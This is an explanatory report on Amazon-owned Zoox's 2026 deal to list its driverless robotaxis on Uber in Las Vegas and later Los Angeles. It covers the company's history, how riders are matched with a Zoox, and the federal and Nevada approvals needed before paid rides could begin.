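# Zoox's 2026 decision to offer its robotaxis on Uber

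## Zoox, Uber and the two ways to book a robotaxi

Zoox, a California subsidiary of Amazon, builds and operates robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers for hire with no human driver. Uber runs one of the world's largest apps for ordering a ride. On 11 March 2026 the two companies agreed to let Uber's users ride in Zoox's vehicles. Those rides began in Las Vegas on 16 November 2026, and Los Angeles is due to follow in 2027.

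Zoox and Uber said in their joint announcement that Zoox would keep offering rides through its own app in both cities, so Uber is an additional way to book. The partnership was still a departure for Zoox, which had never before worked with an outside ride-hailing service. For more than a decade, its leaders had described a company that would make the car, write the driving software and run the service itself.

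### Own apps, platforms and commissions

A ride-hailing platform is an app, such as Uber, that matches riders with vehicles it mostly does not own. A robotaxi company's own app books only the vehicles the company operates. A company that offers the same vehicles through both has a dual listing, which economists call multi-homing.

Hotels have long had the same choice of selling rooms on their own websites, on a booking site, or on both. The booking site keeps part of the price of each room it sells. In ride-hailing, the platform's share of the fare is called its commission, or take rate. Zoox and Uber disclosed no financial terms, but Forbes wrote that Uber would likely receive a percentage of the fare for each ride booked through its app.

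Suppose the hotel has 100 rooms at $200 a night and fills 60 of them through its own website. A booking site that charges a 15% commission fills 20 more. The hotel keeps $170 on each of those rooms, or $3,400 a night, from rooms that would otherwise have been empty. But if those 20 guests would have booked on the hotel's website anyway, the hotel fills no extra rooms and pays the booking site $600 a night. Whether a dual listing is profitable therefore depends largely on whether it attracts new guests or ones who would have booked directly.

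Utilisation is the share of a robotaxi's available time that it spends carrying paying riders, much as occupancy is the share of a hotel's rooms that are filled. A robotaxi earns nothing while it is parked, charging or driving empty to a pickup. The last term, exclusivity, refers to an agreement that riders can book a fleet through only one app in a given city. A hotel could similarly promise to sell its rooms through only one site, perhaps in return for a lower commission.

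### A vehicle with no front

Zoox co-founder Tim Kentley-Klay was an animator and video producer in Melbourne when he came across Google's self-driving project in a blog post in 2012, according to *$800 Million Says a Self-Driving Car Looks Like This*, a Bloomberg Businessweek profile from July 2018. Google was fixing sensors to cars that other firms had designed for human drivers, and Kentley-Klay thought this was a half-measure. He talked his way into a presentation at Google in 2013, but turned down a job offer because the project was not radical enough for him. He then sought out Jesse Levinson, a Stanford engineer who had worked on autonomous cars for years, and they incorporated Zoox on 29 July 2014.

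IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Zoox, the Robo-Taxi Start-up Taking on Google and Uber* described their design the following year. Four passengers would sit facing one another in an electric vehicle with no steering wheel or brake pedal. It would drive equally well in either direction, so it could cross a road to pick someone up without a three-point turn. Kentley-Klay wanted four identical corners, each with its own motor, battery and computer, because he thought Zoox would then need to design and test only a quarter of the components. He hoped to have taxis running by 2020 in a sunny city such as Las Vegas.

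The vehicle Zoox unveiled in December 2020 kept the main features. Levinson told GeekWire in 2021 that each of its four upper corners carried cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) covering 270 degrees. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the wide doors open only on the safer side of the street and that cameras check whether the cabin is clean before the next rider. Levinson's favourite selling point is the seating, which he told Rogelberg (2025) makes a trip with friends "dramatically more social", in *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to move people around in robotaxis*.

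### The plan to do everything

The founders meant to own the service as well as the vehicle. In the recorded talk *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (Stanford eCorner, 2017), Levinson said Zoox would not sell its vehicles. It would "own and operate this fleet", and people would use it "the way you use Uber and Lyft". He compared the approach to the iPhone, for which Apple made both the phone and the software. Zoox would likewise develop its hardware, software and service together.

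The founders said in the same talk that by 2015 they could already summon a prototype by phone on a private site. In 2018 the Bloomberg Businessweek reporter used a Zoox app to call a Toyota Highlander, one of the ordinary cars Zoox used to test its sensors and software, and rode in it from Menlo Park to San Francisco.

Levinson gave GeekWire two main reasons for building so much in-house. He said a company that makes a safety-critical system needs to "own the entire stack" so that it can test and certify the whole system. He also said designers can make different trade-offs when a vehicle is meant for a fleet rather than a private buyer. In 2017 he had spoken of cars that would cover 100,000 miles a year for four years, which ordinary cars are not built to do. He told GeekWire that private cars sit unused 96% of the time, and that many riders could share the cost of a fleet vehicle.

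Both are good arguments for controlling the vehicle and the driving system, but much weaker ones for controlling the booking. Taking requests through Uber doesn't make a robotaxi harder to certify, and an expensive vehicle that has to stay busy benefits from any channel that brings riders. The iPhone comparison also leaves room for a partner, since Apple sold the first iPhone through a phone carrier's shops as well as its own. Levinson told GeekWire that Uber and Lyft could not solve the problem Zoox had set itself, but he was objecting to the cost of paying a human driver, which doesn't apply to a robotaxi booked through their platforms.

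Some people in the field thought the plan too broad. Anthony Levandowski, the Google engineer who had first invited Kentley-Klay to speak there, told Bloomberg Businessweek that making the car was "overly complicated, and the wrong way to go". The magazine wrote that Zoox was trying to beat Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company) at self-driving technology, Tesla at electric vehicles and Uber at ride-hailing, all at once. Levandowski argued that failure at any one of these could sink the company.

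It also took a lot of money. By July 2018 Zoox had raised about $800 million, and its latest investors valued it at $3.2 billion. Two years later Amazon bought it for $1.2 billion. Aicha Evans, a former chief strategy officer at Intel who had become Zoox's chief executive in early 2019, later said the pandemic had forced Zoox to choose between staying private and finding a long-term owner. Amazon announced in June 2020 that Evans and Levinson would keep running Zoox as a standalone business, and described its purpose as ride-hailing. Levinson told Axios in 2026 that Amazon would not have bought the company without the vehicle.

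### What Evans said about Uber and Lyft

The clearest early statement on a partnership comes from May 2022. In Bloomberg's *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans (EXTENDED VERSION)* (2022), Emily Chang suggested that Uber and Lyft looked like obvious partners and asked whether Zoox had talked to them. Evans replied that everyone in the industry talked to everyone else, and that a partnership was a "maybe, maybe not". She said Zoox had worked hard to get where it was and that access to the "customer channel" was important. She would "never say never", but "our goal right now is to go all the way".

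In context, the remark about the customer channel reads more naturally as a reason for Zoox to reach riders itself than as a case for using Uber, which has the customers. Evans followed it with "however" and only then allowed that a partnership was possible. So Zoox preferred to go alone in 2022 but had not ruled out a partnership, and calling the 2026 deal a broken promise overstates what Zoox had promised.

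In December 2022, Evans told the investor Reid Hoffman that Zoox thought about the rider all the time, "starting with, how does the rider know we exist?" In 2026 she pointed to Uber as an answer, saying that visitors to Las Vegas may or may not have heard of Zoox but have probably heard of Uber.

### Free rides in two cities

Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025, about five years after its 2020 target. Mathews (2025), in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*, reported that Zoox had about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Nevada. Riders could travel only between approved stops on or near the Strip, including the Luxor and New York-New York hotels, the Resorts World casino resort, a Topgolf driving range and the entertainment complex AREA15. By then, Waymo was operating in five cities and had driven 100 million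 miles.

The rides were free because Zoox did not yet have regulators' approval to charge for them, as its vehicle lacked the controls that federal rules expect. In November 2025 Zoox also began giving free rides to members of the public in San Francisco. It picked riders there from a waiting list and served only a few neighbourhoods, including SoMa and the Mission District. Reuters' *Zoox and Uber tie up to deploy robotaxis on ride-hailing network* (2026) called this a pilot programme. Rides were still free in both cities at the time of the Uber deal in March 2026, according to PhocusWire.

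Zoox signed with Uber before it had charged any fares. Its own app had shown that people wanted to try the vehicle. In Masters of Scale's *AI & the future of safety* (2026), an interview from May, Evans said about 500,000 people were on the waiting list and nearly 400,000 riders had given feedback. These are large numbers for such a small fleet, but some people who will wait for a free ride in a new kind of vehicle would not pay for the same trip every week. Zoox had no sales through its own app from which to judge how much it needed Uber's customers.

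### How Uber stopped building self-driving cars

Uber had once tried to build self-driving taxis too. When IEEE Spectrum introduced Zoox to its readers in 2015, it named Uber and Google as rival developers. According to Singh in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, Uber worried that it would not survive a driverless future unless it invented the autonomous driver. If another company did so first and ran its own app, Uber's network of human drivers might lose much of its value.

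Uber's self-driving effort was expensive and went badly. In March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investors still put $1 billion into its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in April 2019, in a round led by SoftBank's Vision Fund. The Robot Report ranked this among the largest autonomous-vehicle investments of the year, at five times what Zoox raised that October. Even so, Uber stopped funding its own plan and sold the unit in December 2020 to Aurora, a developer of self-driving technology, within six months of Zoox finding an owner rich enough to keep funding its plan.

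Uber turned to listing other companies' vehicles. Fortune (2025) reported that from 2023 to early 2025 Uber formed more than a dozen partnerships with manufacturers and invested in several self-driving companies. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, argued that Uber could bring riders to robotaxi makers in a business where demand varies considerably. By the time of the Zoox deal, Tesla was the only prominent robotaxi company not working with Uber, according to Fortune (2026).

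On the day of the announcement, Ed Ludlow of Bloomberg interviewed both chief executives. He reminded Evans that she had always described Zoox as a company that owned the vehicle, the app and the service, and asked what had changed. "That hasn't changed," she said, adding that she had also promised to be practical about commercial deployment. Her answer is right about the vehicle and the driving system, which Zoox keeps, but half right about the app, because Zoox still has its own but some passengers will now book through Uber's.

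Khosrowshahi's own comparison in the interview was with McDonald's, Starbucks and Chipotle, which take orders through their own apps and also sell through Uber Eats, Uber's food-delivery service. The hotel is closer to Zoox's position, because it has a fixed number of rooms each night, whereas a restaurant with more orders can usually cook more food, up to a point. Zoox had built only a little more than 100 robotaxis by August 2026, according to Axios, and while one is carrying an Uber customer, nobody using the Zoox app can have it.

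## What the agreement provides and how an Uber rider gets a Zoox

### The March announcement

On 11 March 2026, Zoox and Uber announced that they planned to start offering Zoox robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas "this summer" and in Los Angeles by mid-2027. Uber's customers would have "the opportunity to be matched" with a Zoox on eligible trips, and Zoox would keep its own app. Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) described the deal as a multiyear agreement.

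Matching means that the platform chooses which vehicle answers a ride request. Uber therefore agreed to consider Zoox's vehicles when a customer requests a ride, but not to let the customer order one. The companies did not define an eligible trip, but it must at least start and end inside Zoox's service area, the streets and stops where its robotaxis accept trips.

In the announcement, Zoox chief executive Evans called the deal a chance to continue "advancing the use of autonomous mobility in daily life", and said Zoox would bring a "differentiated rider experience" to people who already like using Uber. Uber chief executive Khosrowshahi praised the vehicle and said Zoox's commitment to safety and its driving technology made it "an ideal partner".

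These statements explain very little. Evans described what Uber's customers would gain, but not what Zoox would gain or why its own app was not enough. Khosrowshahi's praise would suit almost any robotaxi company that works with Uber. TTNews' *Uber Partners With Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) reports that Uber already had more than 20 autonomous partnerships. Evans's remark elsewhere that visitors to Las Vegas have probably heard of Uber is more informative, because it points to a problem that Uber could solve.

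In March the companies would not say whether Uber's customers would pay a fare or how they would share it. Zoox was still waiting for permission to charge, so there would have been no Zoox fare to share if the service had launched before permission came. Quartz noted that the federal road-safety regulator had begun taking public comments on Zoox's request only the day before.

The announcement also did not specify an end date, the number of vehicles, whether Zoox could list with Lyft as well, or who gets a vehicle when customers of both apps want it. Suppose ten Zoox vehicles are free on a Friday evening, eight people request one in the Zoox app, and Uber has eight customers whose trips a Zoox could serve. If Zoox puts its own customers first, only two vehicles go to Uber. If the two apps split the fleet equally, three people in the Zoox app have to wait, even though Uber could have sent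 its customers ordinary cars. Zoox has an obvious reason to prefer the first rule, but that rule gives Uber less reason to promote the vehicles, since fewer would be available to its customers at the busiest hours.

### A launch in November

The launch on 16 November came almost eight weeks after the end of summer. Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) and, in Russian, Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), both published that day, gave no reason for the delay. Permissions account for part of it. Zoox received federal clearance to charge fares only in late July, and Nevada approved an Uber subsidiary to offer paid driverless rides in August. Those approvals left little of the summer for a launch, but they don't explain the wait until mid-November.

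Zoox's small service area may be another part of the answer. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the service opened in 2025 with only five stops. Five stops allow just 20 different one-way trips, while 20 stops would allow 380, since each new stop adds trips to and from all the others. Uber's customers are used to entering any address, so the original service would have suited very few of their requests. The newspaper also reported that Zoox wanted to add stops gradually until its service was as flexible as Uber's or Lyft's.

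By the autumn of 2026 Zoox had moved some way towards this. The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) reported that it had recently added the airport, the Sphere (a concert and entertainment venue) and T-Mobile Arena. On 12 November Zoox extended the service to Downtown and the Arts District, its first move beyond the resort corridor around the Strip. The Uber launch followed four days later. It may have been timed to follow the expansion, though that is only an inference from the dates.

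Zoox's ridership grew while the Uber launch was pending. Quartz reported a total of over 300,000 riders in March, and Axios reported nearly a million by early August across Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, about three months before Uber added the service in November.

### Ordering the ride

A visitor going from the Strip to the Arts District won't find a ride type called Zoox in the Uber app. According to Technopolis News, she may get a Zoox if she orders UberX (the standard ride), Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save (a cheaper ride with a longer wait).

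Uber then picks the vehicle. It may send a car with a human driver, and presumably it usually does, because the Zoox fleet is limited. It can send a Zoox only if one is free and near enough to the hotel, and if the whole trip is within the area Zoox serves. If the visitor were going to a distant suburb, no setting in the app would get her a Zoox.

A rider can improve her chances of getting a Zoox by telling Uber that she would like a robotaxi. In Uber's guide for riders of Motional, a Hyundai-controlled robotaxi company whose cars Uber also offers in Las Vegas, the rider does this by opening "Account", then "Settings", then "Ride Preferences", and switching on "Autonomous vehicles". Technopolis News reported that the setting under ride preferences also raises the odds of a Zoox, and Kommersant added that it does not guarantee one.

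Riders can use the Uber setting to request autonomous vehicles in general, so they may get a Motional instead of a Zoox. That may suit someone who mainly wants to avoid talking to a driver. But Motional uses the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an ordinary electric car that seats three passengers in the back and one in the front, so a group of four can't sit facing one another as they could in a Zoox.

The Las Vegas Focal's *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that Motional kept a human operator in the front seat on Uber rides until 2 December. Khosrowshahi had already told investors on the third-quarter earnings call that Las Vegas was the first US city where Uber's customers could reach two fully driverless partners. That became accurate when Motional removed its operators, about two weeks after the Zoox launch.

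The published lists of ride types for Zoox and Motional differ only on Wait & Save, which Technopolis News lists for Zoox but Uber doesn't list for Motional. If both lists are complete, a Wait & Save request can bring a Zoox or a human driver but never a Motional. A visitor who prefers a Zoox to a Motional might therefore try it, although nothing suggests that a Wait & Save request is more likely than an UberX request to bring a Zoox.

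Khosrowshahi said on the same call that Uber would add a dedicated autonomous option "as availability and reliability improve". Riders who chose it would not be matched with human-driven cars, but they still would not know whether a Zoox or a Motional was coming unless Uber also let them choose the company.

Uber riders pay nothing extra for a driverless vehicle. Kommersant reported this for Zoox on the day of the launch, as did Singh. An UberX request therefore appears to cost the UberX price even when a Zoox arrives. The same trip might cost a different amount in Zoox's own app, since Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned in August that a Zoox could cost more than an Uber.

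### Declining, boarding and getting help

It is clearer what happens after a rider is matched with a Motional robotaxi than with a Zoox. In its March announcement of the Motional service, Uber (2026) said it would notify riders each time it matched them with a robotaxi, and they could then accept it or switch to a ride without one. The Las Vegas Focal described the same choice in December, after the service had stopped using human operators.

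Uber very probably gives Zoox passengers this choice too, though reports of the Zoox launch did not confirm it. The ride types largely overlap, riders use a similar preference setting, and a platform would have trouble defending a rule that forced customers into a driverless car.

The rider's right to decline also affects Zoox. People who open the Zoox app have already decided to ride in a robotaxi, but Uber will match Zoox's vehicles with some customers who never asked for one, and some of them will refuse. Each refusal may waste a little time while Uber finds the customer another car and Zoox's vehicle waits for another request.

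A rider who accepts a Motional checks the number plate and model against the details in the Uber app, then taps "Unlock car" to get in. According to Uber's guide, she has seven minutes to board. If she needs help on the way, she can contact a person through the Uber app or, The Las Vegas Focal reported, from the screen in the car.

Some of these steps may not apply to Zoox, because its vehicle is different and it designed its boarding process for people using its own app. Uber could send Zoox the unlock command when the rider taps a button, or Zoox could unlock the doors itself after confirming that the right passenger has arrived. The launch coverage did not address how the doors would be unlocked or how the two companies would divide customer support.

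Lost property is awkward for a similar reason. Axios reported that Zoox's system warns riders when they leave a phone or a coffee behind. If the visitor misses the warning and leaves her phone on the seat, it goes back to a Zoox depot with the vehicle, but Uber has her account and contact details because she booked there. The two companies need a way to pass her enquiry between them, which they don't need for a Zoox customer. Uber's Motional guide only reminds passengers to check for their belongings before they leave.

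### The same trip in the Zoox app

A visitor who books a trip to the Arts District in the Zoox app can only get a Zoox, so if every one nearby is busy, she has to wait or open another app. Uber can send an ordinary car instead, so its riders can be more certain of a prompt ride, though less certain of getting a Zoox.

The Zoox app also has features made for this vehicle. Find My Zoox lets a rider choose lights and sounds to pick out her robotaxi in a crowded pickup zone. With ZooxCast, she pairs her phone by Bluetooth once, and Zoox's vehicles recognise it on later trips. Axios described Find My Zoox as part of the Zoox app, so someone who booked through Uber may have to look for the vehicle without it.

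TechEBlog's *Amazon Zoox Robotaxi Launch Las Vegas Strip* reported that two of Zoox's original stops, Resorts World and AREA15, had concierges for first-time riders. The Zoox app showed waiting times and number plates, and a "Help" button connected passengers to remote support. Uber's customers are likely to include many more first-time riders, some of whom will first learn about Zoox when they are notified that one of its vehicles is coming.

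Kommersant named the Strip, Downtown and the Arts District as the parts of the city for Zoox rides on Uber. Zoox serves all three through its own app. It runs from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, so Uber customers presumably can't get a Zoox between 3 and 6 a.m., though they can still order other cars.

The Zoox app may be enough for a tourist who spends three days between the Strip and Downtown. But a resident who commutes from a suburb will need Uber or her own car for most trips, and may never think to install an app that covers only a few of them. Uber can offer her a Zoox when she takes one of those few trips.

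### Rides to and from the airport

Zoox began its first airport service in September 2026, at Harry Reid International Airport. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported on 3 September that travellers could book rides between the airport and the Strip. *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026) described the service more broadly, as a link between the airport and nearby destinations. Passengers had to use the Zoox app because Zoox was not yet on Uber.

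It is unclear whether an Uber customer can now get a Zoox at the airport. Kommersant did not name the airport among the areas for Zoox rides on Uber, but it gave those areas only as examples. Technopolis News did not mention airport rides either.

This gap matters more than most of the other missing details because a visitor's first ride in Las Vegas is often from the airport to a hotel. Visitors probably already have Uber and are less likely to have the Zoox app. If Evans wants Uber to introduce Zoox to visitors who have never heard of it, the airport is the obvious place to start.

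Zoox could also benefit from keeping the airport off Uber. A traveller who wanted a Zoox from the terminal would have to install the Zoox app, and might keep using it for the rest of her stay. Zoox would keep the whole fare for each of those trips, but it would lose the travellers who open Uber and take whatever car it offers.

### What each company does

Zoox still does almost all the physical work, including running its vehicles' depots. Technopolis News reported that Uber said it would not handle maintenance or other services for Zoox in Las Vegas, unlike in its arrangements with other autonomous vehicle developers.

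This division suits Zoox because it was already running its fleet in the city before Uber's customers arrived, and its staff know a vehicle with no front and no steering wheel better than an outside garage would. Zoox also remains responsible for the cabin, including dirty seats and broken doors, even when the passenger booked through Uber.

Uber takes the request, decides whether to offer it to a Zoox and handles the customer's payment. It does not clean, charge or repair the vehicles, so any commission would pay mainly for finding the customer and handling the booking. If the commission in another of Uber's robotaxi deals also covered that work, its percentage would be a poor guide to this one.

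Along with the November launch, Uber and Zoox announced a multiyear agreement to act as ride-hailing and robotaxi partners for the Las Vegas properties of MGM Resorts International, a casino and hotel company. Technopolis News reported that Uber and Zoox would work together on pickup and drop-off points and on signs to help riders find the robotaxis.

A fixed pickup point with clear signs saves time for both the passenger and the robotaxi. A large casino resort can have several entrances, and a guest may walk for some minutes just to get out of the building. A human driver who can't find a passenger can phone or wave from the kerb. A robotaxi has no driver to do either, and it can't carry anyone else while it waits at the wrong door.

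Zoox's original stops already included two MGM hotels, Luxor and New York-New York. The new agreement covers MGM's Las Vegas properties more generally. Better pickup points should also help people who book in the Zoox app, since they ride in the same vehicles. This part of the partnership could therefore benefit Zoox even on trips that earn Uber nothing.

### The plan for Los Angeles

Technopolis News reported in November that Zoox would follow a different order in Los Angeles, starting before the end of 2026 with rides for employees, their families and friends. Commercial service and rides on Uber are both due in 2027. The March announcement set a mid-2027 deadline for the Uber launch, but the November reports gave only the year. The deadline may have been loosened, or the reports may just have been less specific.

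In Las Vegas, Zoox had been open to the public for 14 months before it appeared on Uber. During that time, people who wanted to try it had to install the Zoox app, and some of them will have kept it. If Zoox becomes available in Los Angeles through its own app and through Uber in the same year, it will have much less time to find its own customers before Uber starts sending it riders.

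## Permission to charge fares in Las Vegas and Los Angeles

When Zoox signed with Uber in March 2026, it had no permission to charge for rides in any city. It needed federal clearance because of its vehicle's design, and clearance from each state because it wanted to carry paying passengers. In Nevada, Uber also needed a permit, although it owns none of the vehicles.

### A car with no brake pedal

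The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum federal standards for vehicle equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle or put it into commercial use unless it meets every applicable standard. The standards don't yet cover how well a car drives itself, and Insurance Journal (2026) noted that a fully self-driving car needs no approval from NHTSA if it has the required human controls.

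Waymo's current fleet needs no such approval, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Its converted cars have a steering wheel and pedals that already satisfy the rules, while Zoox's vehicle has neither. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) explains that one standard requires a brake pedal, which Zoox left out because no human is ever meant to drive the vehicle.

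Zoox asked for exemptions from parts of eight standards. They cover windscreen defrosting (No. 103), windscreen wiping and washing (104), lamps and reflectors (108), rear visibility (111), brakes (135), protection for occupants who hit the interior (201), windows (205) and occupant crash protection (208).

Several of these rules exist mainly so that a driver can see out. The exemption from the crash-protection standard is probably less alarming than it sounds. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA said its own planned changes to standards 201 and 208 concerned sun visors and warning labels. Zoox's exemption may go further, but it covers only portions of each standard, and NHTSA had already insisted on a seat belt at every seat.

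### Permission to demonstrate the vehicle

Zoox at first said that it needed no exemption. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in December 2024 Zoox told California's Public Utilities Commission that its robotaxi met all applicable federal standards. Zoox (2025) quoted that statement in a later letter to the commission. NHTSA was investigating the self-certification.

On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and closed the investigation. NHTSA announced that, in return, Zoox would remove or cover every statement that its vehicles complied with the standards. In its closing summary, NHTSA said Zoox had also taken some 2023 models off public roads. Zoox was the first company to receive such an exemption for American-built vehicles, because only imported vehicles had qualified until April 2025.

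A demonstration exemption let Zoox show its service to the public, but in the approval letter, NHTSA (2025) prohibited any fare that Zoox would keep. Zoox also had to tell passengers before they boarded that they were taking part in a demonstration.

The letter limited Zoox to 50 vehicles on the road at once until it had reported on a full month of operation and met the agency to discuss the results. That may be why Zoox had only about 50 vehicles across two cities when it opened in Las Vegas five weeks later. Zoox also had to ask before changing its routes or operating conditions and allow at least 45 days for an answer, a long wait for a company trying to add stops.

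To charge fares, Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations, which allows a company to build and deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every US safety standard.

| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 August 2025 to 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Fares | None that Zoox keeps | Allowed, with state and local approval |
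| Vehicles | Only those listed in the letter | Up to 2,500 in each 12 months |
| Operating area | Listed routes and areas in Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County (which includes Las Vegas) | Subject to authorisations that NHTSA can widen |

### Eleven months to a decision

Zoox filed its Part 555 petition on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration exemption. On 25 September NHTSA (2025) announced that it had the petition and would review it before inviting comments. The agency then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, the driving system and the service. The public file contains Zoox's answers and additional documents, dated from January to early March 2026.

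On 10 March 2026, the day before the Uber deal, NHTSA requested public comments on Zoox's petition. The timing may be a coincidence, but Zoox knew by then that the petition had reached the public comment stage.

Zoox did not know whether NHTSA would grant its request. NHTSA wrote in the notice that it had made no decision on the merits, and earlier applicants had fared badly. Insurance Journal recounted that General Motors petitioned in 2018 to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, and withdrew the request in 2020. General Motors tried again in 2022 and withdrew that request in October 2024. When Zoox and Uber promised a launch "this summer", they were predicting that NHTSA would grant within months the kind of approval it had never given General Motors.

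The comment period ended on 10 April, and the Federal Register lists 120 comments. NHTSA approved the petition on 29 July, according to Carrier Management (2026). The exemption took effect on 31 July, four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire. The law firm Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as only the second Part 555 exemption for an autonomous vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers.

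The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is the highest that current law allows and far more than Zoox could use soon. Zoox had 105 robotaxis in July, so it would have to build almost 24 times that number in one year to reach the limit.

At the same time, NHTSA extended Part 555 to vehicles that already existed, a change Zoox needed just as much. Sidley explains that Part 555 had on its face covered only vehicles built after the exemption was issued. Without the change, an exemption could have let Zoox charge for rides only in robotaxis it had yet to build, not in the hundred or so it was already running.

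### What NHTSA's safety finding covers

The law allows an exemption on any of four grounds if it also serves the public interest. Zoox argued that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets them all. NHTSA (2026) accepted this argument in its notice granting the exemption.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Carrier Management that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately.

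NHTSA can measure how quickly a vehicle stops, whether or not it has a brake pedal, but it has no comparable standard for what a robotaxi should do when a firefighter waves it away from a burning building. The agency's finding is therefore good evidence that Zoox built a sound vehicle, but much weaker evidence that the vehicle drives well. Morrison said he expected the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration.

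### The conditions on the exemption

NHTSA dealt with this uncertainty by keeping control over how Zoox uses the vehicles. It will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox can start with a limited service and ask to expand it without filing a new petition each time.

The law firm Baker Donelson summarised the main conditions in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, and it may not operate in bad weather. It must also tell the agency about major software and hardware releases.

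Zoox must file monthly reports of events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the driving system. After a crash or other incident, it must supply data, video and any police report within a set time. Carrier Management reported that all remote operators must work in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles run.

The demonstration letter, for example, required Zoox to report a crash within one business day, and to report a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes within five business days. Zoox also had to include in its monthly reports any loss of connection to the operations centre that lasted longer than 15 seconds.

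NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion. Baker Donelson also describes a "kill switch" requirement, under which the agency can order every vehicle to stop operating if it finds an imminent safety risk.

Zoox holds the exemption, so it keeps these duties however the passenger books. Trips booked on Uber require the same remote staff and reports as trips booked in the Zoox app.

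The exemption lasts only two years. According to Sidley, NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which Zoox needed an exemption, and the agency says vehicles like Zoox's may eventually need no individual exemption. If those revisions are late, Zoox will have to seek another exemption in 2028, perhaps only a year after it starts charging fares in Los Angeles.

### Nevada's permits for Zoox and Uber

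AP (2026) reported that even with federal permission, Zoox could charge for rides in Las Vegas only after it had state and local approval.

The Nevada Revised Statutes (2026) define an autonomous vehicle network company as an entity that, "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle". A company can meet this definition without owning the vehicle. The statutes' section *Permit required for companies* (2019) requires such companies to hold a permit to do business in the state. Zoox and Uber each connect passengers to the vehicles through their own apps, so each needed a permit.

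Zoox wanted to run up to 100 vehicles in Nevada in its first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025), dated 17 January. While the state regulator considered the application, it gave Zoox temporary permission to operate. The authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), issued on 18 June, allowed "free rides only" and no more than 65 vehicles.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was still working with Nevada's regulators at the end of July 2026 but expected to start charging fares in August. It started on 10 August, ten days after the federal exemption took effect. Zoox had evidently prepared to charge fares and was already carrying passengers over the same routes for free.

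Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that Zoox charges a base fare plus amounts for time and distance. It calculates these amounts from the best route, so the rider pays no more if the robotaxi takes a longer one. Zoox shows any special fee, such as one for an airport trip, before the ride.

Zoox said its prices would be similar to the "comfort" tier on other ride-hailing services, which Reuters said cost about 20% to 40% more than a standard ride. If an UberX to the Arts District costs $15, the same trip in the Zoox app might cost $18 to $21. An UberX customer matched with a Zoox would pay $15.

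Uber's permit came next, on 20 August, when the Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners unanimously approved applications from Waymo, Tesla and the Uber subsidiary Aviari Services. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026), Aviari could have up to 1,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County during its first 12 months. Waymo received the same limit and Tesla 5,000. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reported that Uber would use its allowance with Zoox and Motional.

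That allowance is the maximum Uber may offer, and most of it will probably go unused in the first year, because Zoox had asked for only 100 vehicles in its own application and has to spread its fleet over several cities. The authority did not explain in its announcement whether a Zoox that takes bookings from both apps counts towards both companies' limits. This makes no difference yet with so few vehicles, but it could if Zoox's Las Vegas fleet exceeds the limit in its own permit.

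The authority attached conditions to the approval. Before carrying anyone, Uber had to provide vehicle inspection documents, arrange insurance, submit its rates and give regulators information about its app. It also had to give first responders a contact they could reach at any hour. The authority must consent to any later change to the approved area or operating conditions.

The permit area includes Harry Reid International Airport, but a company also needs authorisation from the Clark County Department of Aviation to serve the airport. Zoox's authorisation for its own airport service may not cover trips that Uber arranges, so Uber might need its own before it can offer Zoox rides to arriving passengers.

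### Do the approvals explain the November launch?

Zoox had said that it would launch its own paid service before launching on Uber, which ruled out a start on Uber before 10 August. The companies could have started earlier with free rides, but Uber would have had little reason to agree, because each free Zoox trip might have replaced an UberX trip on which Uber earned a commission. The companies therefore needed the federal exemption for a launch to make commercial sense.

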